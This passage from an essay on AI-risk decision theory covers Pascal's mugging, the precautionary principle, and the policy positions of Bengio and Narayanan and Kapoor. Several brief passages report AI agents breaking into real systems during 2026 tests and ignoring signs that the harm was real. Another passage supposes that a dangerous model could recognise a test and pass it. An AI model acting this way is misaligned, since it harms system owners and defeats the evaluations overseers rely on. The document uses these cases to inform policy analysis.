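A fanatical donor lets someone die and almost certainly achieves nothing. Kosonen describes a further problem, using a game in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2^*n* happy lives if that takes *n* flips. The expected prize is infinite, so a fanatic would rather play again than keep any prize they had won. Suppose they hold a ticket for a slightly better version of the game, which pays one extra life. They know that once they see the result, they will pay $100 to exchange their prize for a new ordinary game. They would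 therefore pay $50 now to prevent themselves from making the exchange, even though they could keep the ticket for free.

### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty doesn't depend on muggers or magic. In their example, someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Then he offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on.

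| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 693 | 10^693 | About 50% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than one in 10^21 |

Every trade looks like a good one, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three faults:

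- **It is reckless.** It can favour giving up a certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a larger one.
- **It is timid.** At some point it allows someone to refuse any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in the probability.
- **It is not transitive.** Each ticket can be better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first.

Timidity has odd results when the prize is already unlikely. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Under a timid theory, this might be at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose a win saves 10,000 lives instead, except that 1% of wins save only 999. That seems much better. We can repeat this change, each time saving ten times as many people in the usual case and one fewer in the exceptional case. After 1,000 steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance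 of saving a vast number of people and saves nobody otherwise. If every step is an improvement, this raffle is better than the first, so the timid ranking is wrong.

Capping value and ignoring small probabilities are both timid, and paying the mugger is reckless. Distrusting large promises and considering other possible muggers are good reasons to refuse the mugger, but they don't help with the devil's offer because its odds are known. Every theory has a serious fault, so a strange conclusion about muggers isn't enough to discredit expected-value reasoning about ordinary risks. Critics still have to show that AI risk is more like the mugger's offer than like an ordinary risk.

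### One in a million is not unusual

Lewis, who works on existential risks, argues that people routinely act on one-in-a-million chances and consider it prudent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one in a million flights ends in a fatal crash caused by engine failure. Pilots still plan for engine failure before every take-off. In an election with more than 10 million voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote may be below one in a million, yet few people think voters are falling for a Pascal's mugging. Astronomers search for asteroids that could devastate the planet, although the chance of such an impact is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

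Lewis argues that anyone who thinks these efforts are not worth their cost should show this with a calculation, rather than dismiss them as Pascal's muggings. He does not claim that all of the efforts are worth their cost, and he allows that different rules might apply to probabilities around one in 10^60.

The airline and seatbelt examples are among the weaker ones. Airlines repeat the same precautions on millions of flights, so in total those precautions are nearly certain to save lives. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes this objection about seatbelts. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, so people who always wear a seatbelt may be responding to that risk and not to the tiny risk of each journey. Their habit therefore doesn't show that they would make a large sacrifice for a single one-in-a-million chance. Asteroid searches are a closer match to AI, because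 one impact could kill everyone.

Price partly answers the mugging objection by replying that most estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are far higher than one in a million. Even the median sceptic's estimate, 0.12%, is 1,200 times higher.

### The chance of making a difference

In April 2026, Thornley pointed out in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that a high risk of catastrophe doesn't show that anyone can reduce it. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to make it land on heaven in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. Whether the offer is worth taking depends on the chance that paying would change the outcome.

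Thornley thinks working on AI safety passes this test because his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. That argument is weak, since such distant connections give hardly anyone a noticeable effect on policy. A commenter on the post suggested a better argument, that many small contributions can add up to a large one.

Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together cut a 1% risk of extinction by a tenth. The risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000. Each person averts on average one in 10 million of it, which among eight billion people is worth 800 expected deaths. The result depends heavily on the original risk:

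| Original risk | Average reduction per person | Expected deaths averted per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | One in 10 million | 800 |
| 0.12% (the median sceptic) | One in 83 million | 96 |
| One in a million | One in 100 billion | 0.08 |

One in 10 million is below Lewis's one in a million, so someone who treated that as a strict threshold would ignore it. If all 10,000 people did the same, like the people with missiles, together they would give up a one in 1,000 chance of saving everyone. Pascal put the mugger's chance of keeping his promise a billion times lower than one in 10 million, and there were no other people whose chances could be added to it.

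A career in AI safety may still be the wrong choice if donating to charity would prevent more deaths. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that it costs about $3,710 to prevent a child's death from malaria by distributing bednets. At that price, someone who gave $40,000 a year for 40 years would prevent about 430 deaths, and could be much more confident of the result. On these figures, AI safety is the better choice if the risk is 1%, but bednets are better if it is 0.12%. Bednets would also be better at 1% if the 10,000 people would cut the risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth.

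A government, unlike any one person, can pay for the whole effort. Another commenter said that most arguments about AI risk concern what society should do, and that if the risk is high, it is fairly safe to assume that governments could reduce it. *Summary*, an account of Kosonen's paper on tiny probabilities and the far future, gives an estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000. That would avert 80,000 expected deaths at $12,500 each. Kosonen therefore argues that a policy of ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't justify dismissing the risk. The estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, which leads to a better objection.

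### When nothing supports the number

A sceptic can grant that small probabilities sometimes matter and object that Pascal made up the one he used. If he had said one in 10 sextillion (10^22) instead of one in 10 quadrillion, the offer would have been worth a ten-thousandth of a day instead of 100 days. Pascal had no evidence for either figure, yet his decision depended on which one he chose.

Rethink Priorities defends ignoring some small probabilities by distinguishing those that are known precisely from those that are not. The chance that a fair coin lands heads 50 times in a row is tiny but known. When someone assigns a probability to a strange theory of the world, the evidence is usually too coarse to distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion. Rethink Priorities argues that people may sometimes round such a probability down to zero. The threshold for ignoring a probability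 is then less arbitrary, because it depends on how precise the evidence is.

The programmer Bram Cohen also wants evidence. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, he imagines a con artist who claims to be an alien in need of help. Cohen replies that he would gladly help a real alien but must first see some proof, because money he gives to con artists can't go to a real alien who turns up later. He then turns to people who predict that AI will inevitably bring disaster.

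This objection is much stronger than complaining that the probability is small, but its force against concern about AI depends on which probability it targets. We can test claims about the danger itself against some evidence, whereas Pascal had no comparable way to test the mugger's story. In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems, and some models ignored signs that the harm was real. That doesn't establish whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%, and a sceptic can fairly say that recklessness in a hacking test is very different from causing extinction. Evidence can also lower the estimate, as it did when Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions less often in simulations.

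Treating the risk as negligible also requires evidence. If the evidence is too coarse to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 5% risk, it can't show that the risk is one in a billion.

The sceptic has a better case about the chance of making a difference. People who work on AI safety disagree about which projects help, and some think that well-regarded projects make catastrophe more likely, for instance by speeding up AI development. If a donor has no reason to think that a project is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, the two possibilities cancel out, as they did for Hiller and Hasan's Pascal. A high risk of catastrophe doesn't change this, because it makes both possibilities matter more.

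### Which arguments about AI it defeats

The objection works best against arguments that rely on an enormous future to make up for a negligible chance of success. Bostrom's estimate of 10 million billion future lives would make even a one-in-a-quadrillion reduction in risk worth ten lives, and a larger estimate could justify almost anything. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes a mugger in a pub who uses this kind of reasoning to ask for a free pint, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic. Tarsney (2022) found that on some plausible views, the case for prioritizing the far future depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

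In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) argues that it is hard to find a principle that rules out mainstream work on the long-term future without also ruling out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he also calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

The objection also defeats the demand that developers stop building AI because nobody can prove it won't kill everyone. Nobody can rule out that stopping would also doom humanity, perhaps by leaving it without the means to survive some other disaster.

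The Pascal's mugging objection does not apply to arguments that count only people alive today, start from a risk of 0.1% or more that has some evidence behind it, and recommend something with a fairly clear benefit, such as searching test records for break-ins. Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending is mostly of this kind. If they have overestimated the effect of that spending, the money may be wasted, as it may be on a bridge or a vaccine programme.

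Promises about the benefits of AI can also be Pascal's muggings. Another reader of Thornley's post imagines a stranger who asks Microsoft's chief executive for $140 billion and promises in return to create God and make the executive God's boss. An investor who pays because the prize would be so large, without evidence that the plan could work, makes the same mistake as Pascal.

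## Deciding when no probability can be trusted

Expected-value reasoning needs a probability, but estimates for an AI catastrophe differ enormously and rest mostly on personal judgement. Someone who trusts none of them still has to decide what to do. Decision theorists call this *uncertainty*, as opposed to *risk*, where people know the probabilities.

The precautionary principle is the best-known guide to such decisions. It became popular in environmental policy partly because governments had often waited too long for proof. By the time scientists had established that asbestos caused lung disease, for example, it was too late to prevent much of the harm.

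### The parts of a precautionary rule

"Better safe than sorry" is too vague to follow. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every usable version of the principle has the same three parts, as Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain:

- the harm that an activity might do
- how much evidence there must be that the activity would cause it
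- what people must then do about it

Changing any part produces a different rule. "If a pesticide could poison a river, ban it" and "If there is good evidence that a pesticide poisons rivers, test the water every month" are both precautionary, but only the first stops farmers from using the pesticide. Turner and Hartzell add that a precaution can mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, or preparing to repair it afterwards. For AI, that could mean not training a model, training it to refuse dangerous requests, restricting which systems it can reach, or keeping backups of those systems.

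The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. It covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, and says governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can still comply if it does nothing for some other reason.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in Wisconsin in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces both texts. The Wingspread statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, calls for precautions before science has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Critics often read this as requiring proof that the activity is completely safe. Defenders of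 the statement usually mean a lower standard of proof, which someone still has to choose.

### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong form of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all." Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Genetically modified crops might harm wildlife, but banning them might leave more people hungry. A regulator who had to avoid every possible harm could neither allow the crops nor ban them.

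Limiting the rule to catastrophes doesn't solve this. Manson considered a "catastrophe principle," under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, and objected that the precaution could also lead to a catastrophe. The same reply defeats Pascal's argument for believing in God, since some other god might punish people who believe out of fear.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. Losses bother them more than missed gains of the same size, they trust nature more than technology, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Someone who vividly imagines AI taking over may forget the patients an AI-designed drug would have saved. The same bias can affect sceptics, who may find it easier to imagine losing a tool they use every day than a disaster that has never happened.

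The weak form of the precautionary principle faces the opposite complaint, that it is trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this pair of criticisms the dilemma objection. He also explains that a common repair, requiring some minimum amount of evidence of harm, fails because the side effects of the precaution could sometimes meet that minimum too.

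Each half of the dilemma has a partial answer. Even the weak form rules out something people do, because industries and governments have often used uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. The risks of acting and of not acting are also seldom equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Steel examined alleged cases of excessive precaution, he found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had done something mild and easy to reverse, such as putting a warning label on products containing saccharin. This supports mild, reversible precautions but is little help in judging a drastic one.

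### Preparing for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to avoid the dilemma by limiting the principle to certain situations. He starts from the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is usually too cautious. If one bet pays $6 or $7 and another pays $5 or $15, someone following maximin takes the first, giving up a possible extra $8 to avoid being $1 worse off. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but allows exceptions.

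Gardiner (2004) argues that maximin is reasonable under three conditions, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. People have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about what they might gain by taking the risk.
3. Taking the risk could lead to an outcome they could not accept.

A later version adds that the threat must be realistic. According to Hopster, this is the only point that everyone who works on the principle seems to agree on.

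Gardiner thinks climate change meets his conditions. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows how likely the abrupt ones are. Stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2% of world output, which he considers small compared with a catastrophe. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who said a permanent 2% loss would mean that Americans double their income in 2062 instead of 2060.

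Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy, because people should obviously prevent a catastrophe if they can do so at almost no cost. Other decision rules give the same answer in that case, so it doesn't show which rule to follow when precautions are expensive.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding a chemical might save the lake, be unnecessary, or fail, and would do some harm to animals in every case. Suppose the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

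| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Someone following maximin does nothing, because its worst result, −12, is better than −17. Someone following *minimax regret* compares each result with the best possible in the same circumstances and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Adding the chemical can be at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing can be 7 worse than adding it, so this person adds the chemical. Both rules have supporters who call them precautionary. *There is no core to precaution* argues, against Gardiner, that no single rule can capture the idea of precaution.

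### A pause, mandatory tests and incident reports

Even if we accept Gardiner's conditions, the answer they give about AI depends on the precaution. The table applies them to a worldwide pause in training more capable models, a law requiring tests before release, and a law requiring developers to report serious incidents. It also shows whether each precaution would improve the worst outcome, which maximin itself requires.

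| | Worldwide pause | Mandatory testing | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable probability of catastrophe? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic threat? | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably |
| Little to lose? | Only if it is short | Only if the standard is achievable | Yes |
| Unacceptable outcome without it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better worst outcome with it? | Perhaps, while it lasts | No | No |

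Someone who trusts the LEAP experts' median forecast of 2% by 2050 should use expected value instead of maximin. Even without trusting that forecast, one can estimate part of the benefit of incident reporting, because ordinary break-ins and malfunctions happen often enough to tally.

*A realistic threat.* In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems, so loss of control is not purely hypothetical. People still dispute whether it could realistically kill millions. A sceptic who thinks it could not should reject the maximin case for all three measures, but might still want incident reports to prevent more break-ins.

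*Little to lose.* A long pause could delay treatments that would save many lives, so it fails this condition for anyone who expects AI to bring large medical benefits. How much we would lose by requiring tests depends on what a developer must show. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that no finite set of tests can fully establish that a general-purpose system is safe, so a law demanding proof of safety would amount to a ban. Requiring developers to run particular tests and publish the results would mean a much smaller loss. Reporting incidents takes staff time and may embarrass a company, but it need not delay anything.

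*The worst outcome.* Someone who looked only at the worst outcome would see no reason to adopt either law, because a catastrophe would be possible with or without them. An effective worldwide pause might prevent one for a while, but existing models would remain, and a pause in only one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. A dangerous model might recognise a test and pass it, and a report can't prevent a catastrophe by itself.

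That result is strange because testing and reporting are the measures that risk the least. The case for them is that they make a catastrophe less likely or give people earlier warning of one, and maximin ignores both benefits.

### Keeping precautions in proportion

Steel's own version can take these benefits into account. He lets people adjust all three of Manson's parts, but requires the precaution to be in proportion to the threat. This involves two tests:

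- *Consistency.* The rule that justifies a precaution must not also count against it.
- *Efficiency.* Among the precautions that pass the consistency test, people should prefer the cheaper ones.

Suppose the rule is "If an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe, stop it." A pause in AI development fails the consistency test, because it could also cause a catastrophe, perhaps by leaving people without a vaccine that AI would have helped to design. Now suppose the rule also requires experimental evidence of how the catastrophe could begin. Tests in which AI agents attacked real systems might meet that requirement, while there is much less evidence that a short pause would cause a disaster, so the pause could pass the consistency test. But if the rule required proof, AI development would not meet the requirement either, and uncertainty would again be an excuse for doing nothing.

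Which precaution is least burdensome depends on what it has to achieve. Incident reporting may be enough for early warning. It is not enough to prevent anyone from building a system people can't control, and testing is enough for that only if the tests can detect such a system. Two people could therefore accept Steel's approach and still disagree about a pause because one trusts the tests more.

Mandatory testing also gives companies a reason to look for problems. If the law treats a product as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to find out. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends putting the burden of proof on firms partly because they must then research the risks of what they sell. Independent checks would also help, but they may be rare in AI safety research. In a pilot sample of ten papers, Navaie found none that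 cited an independent check of its main claim.

### Bengio and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two of the most developed positions on AI policy agree that nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe. In his 2024 essay, Bengio cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm from AI. He calls such figures an important signal but not enough to base policy on alone. His main argument, which doesn't depend on a probability estimate, is that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, nobody knows how to make such systems behave as intended, and somebody might deliberately give one a dangerous goal.

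Bengio would therefore accept finding a cure for cancer "a bit later" in return for time to learn how to control AI. If all countries cooperated perfectly, he writes, they could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AI. Because they don't, he recommends treaties, regulation and much more safety research.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that governments should choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the beliefs behind them turn out to be wrong. They mainly recommend *resilience*, which means limiting the damage from shocks and recovering from them. A resilient society would secure its power stations against attack and help programmers use AI to find flaws in their software before criminals do.

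They oppose most *nonproliferation* policies, which limit who can have powerful AI. Examples are requiring a licence to build it or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions would be very hard to enforce and could increase the danger:

- If many products relied on one company's model, an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit them all, much as worms spread among Windows computers in the 2000s.
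- Only the few companies allowed to build advanced models could study them closely, so fewer people would do safety research.
- Governments might neglect other defences and then be unprepared if somebody stole a model.

These are real drawbacks, but how much they matter depends on where the main danger lies. Giving defenders wide access makes sense if the danger comes from people misusing AI, but if a single uncontrolled system could overwhelm every defence, wide access creates more chances for someone to build or release one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and say governments should promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. As Bengio had pointed out in 2024, developers can't fix newly discovered weaknesses in open models after release.

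The two sides also disagree about which failures will come first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has proved reliable on less important tasks, so a badly behaved system would fail early. The break-ins of 2026 partly support this view, since the failures appeared before any catastrophe and developers could study them. But the models did real damage during tests, before anyone had decided to trust them with important work.

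Finally, they disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone decides not to worry. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. More evidence about AI could narrow this disagreement, but part of it is about what governments may do to their citizens.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Bengio on many practical policies, including more research on AI risks, more transparency from developers, stronger cybersecurity, more technical expertise in government and more international cooperation. They also recommend early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which they describe as useful whatever AI turns out to be like. Nothing in Bengio's argument counts against these measures. Incident reporting is also supported by a case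 from 2026, when Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look.

### One risk, three ways of reasoning

Suppose a company wants AI agents to run a country's electricity grid without human approval. In trials, the agents have done this for 1,000 days with no serious failure. In the worst case, they could wreck the equipment and cut off power for months, killing a million people. Keeping human operators in charge for another year would cost $500 million and prevent that outcome during that year. Half the engineers put the chance of the worst case over the year at one in 1,000, and the other half put it at one in a million.

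| Way of reasoning | Recommendation | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-failure argument | Let the agents run the grid | A near miss, or a condition the trials left out |
| Expected value | Keep the operators | Good evidence that the chance is below one in 20,000 |
| Precaution (maximin) | Keep the operators | Evidence that the operators could cause an equally bad blackout |

Someone using the rare-failure argument relies on the 1,000 days without a failure. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3% a day. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure within a year is about two in three. A storm unlike any in the trials could also make the record irrelevant.

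Losing a million lives, valued at $10 million each, would be a $10 trillion loss, so under the expected-value rule it is worth spending $500 million to remove a risk above one in 20,000. Giving the two groups of engineers equal weight produces an estimate of about one in 2,000, which is above that threshold. On the lower estimate alone, keeping the operators would be worth only $10 million.

A person following Gardiner would say that the engineers disagree too much for anyone to trust an average. The country can easily afford $500 million, a blackout lasting months is unacceptable, and the operators can prevent it. But if the operators would react too slowly to stop a cyberattack that could do the same damage, the worst outcome would be equally bad with or without them, and maximin would no longer favour them.

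Now suppose a convincing study shows that the chance is one in 100,000. Someone using expected value should let the agents take over. So should someone following Gardiner, because his conditions no longer hold once there is a reliable probability.

### Reversibility and the value of waiting

It can be worth delaying a decision that is hard to undo, even when going ahead looks better than never going ahead. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a reversible option has extra value, called *quasi-option value*, if people are uncertain now and expect to learn more later. For example, a rainforest can hardly be restored once it is cut down, so leaving it standing this year keeps open the choice of whether to cut it down next year.

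Publishing an open-weight model is a similar choice. Suppose society would gain $10 billion if the model is safe and lose $8 billion if it has a hidden flaw, and both are equally likely. Publishing it now has an expected value of $1 billion. Alternatively, the developer could test it for a year, which would cost society $1 billion in delayed benefits but would certainly reveal any flaw. Half the time, the developer would then publish and society would gain $9 billion. The other half, the developer would keep the model private and society would lose only the $1 billion. The expected value of waiting is

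0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = $4 billion.

This is an ordinary expected-value calculation, so it doesn't require any special fear of disaster. But the tests have to work well enough. If they would catch only a quarter of flaws, waiting would be worth $1 billion, the same as publishing at once.

The irreversibility of the release also matters. Suppose the developer could provide the same benefits by running the model on its own servers, and could withdraw it at the first sign of a flaw, after only $1 billion of damage. Releasing it this way immediately would be worth $4.5 billion, more than waiting. A reversible release can therefore be a better way to learn than a delay, provided the first sign of a flaw is not itself a catastrophe.

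Extinction cannot be reversed, which is a reason to delay steps that might lead to it. But delay can also do permanent harm. Patients can die before a delayed treatment arrives, and a careful developer that pauses alone may never catch up with a careless one.

Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. They think research could similarly show whether a catastrophe from misaligned AI is a real possibility. Unlike the asteroid, however, AI changes while people study it. Developers release new models every few months, so researchers may finish studying one system after a more capable one has replaced it.

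Governments can prepare for a pause without starting one. Bengio points out that agreeing on laws and treaties can take years, and suggests building controls into advanced chips so that countries can check how others are using them. Preparing these controls would cost much less than a pause and keep the option of a pause open. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such monitoring to become less practical as training gets cheaper, so the option might not last.
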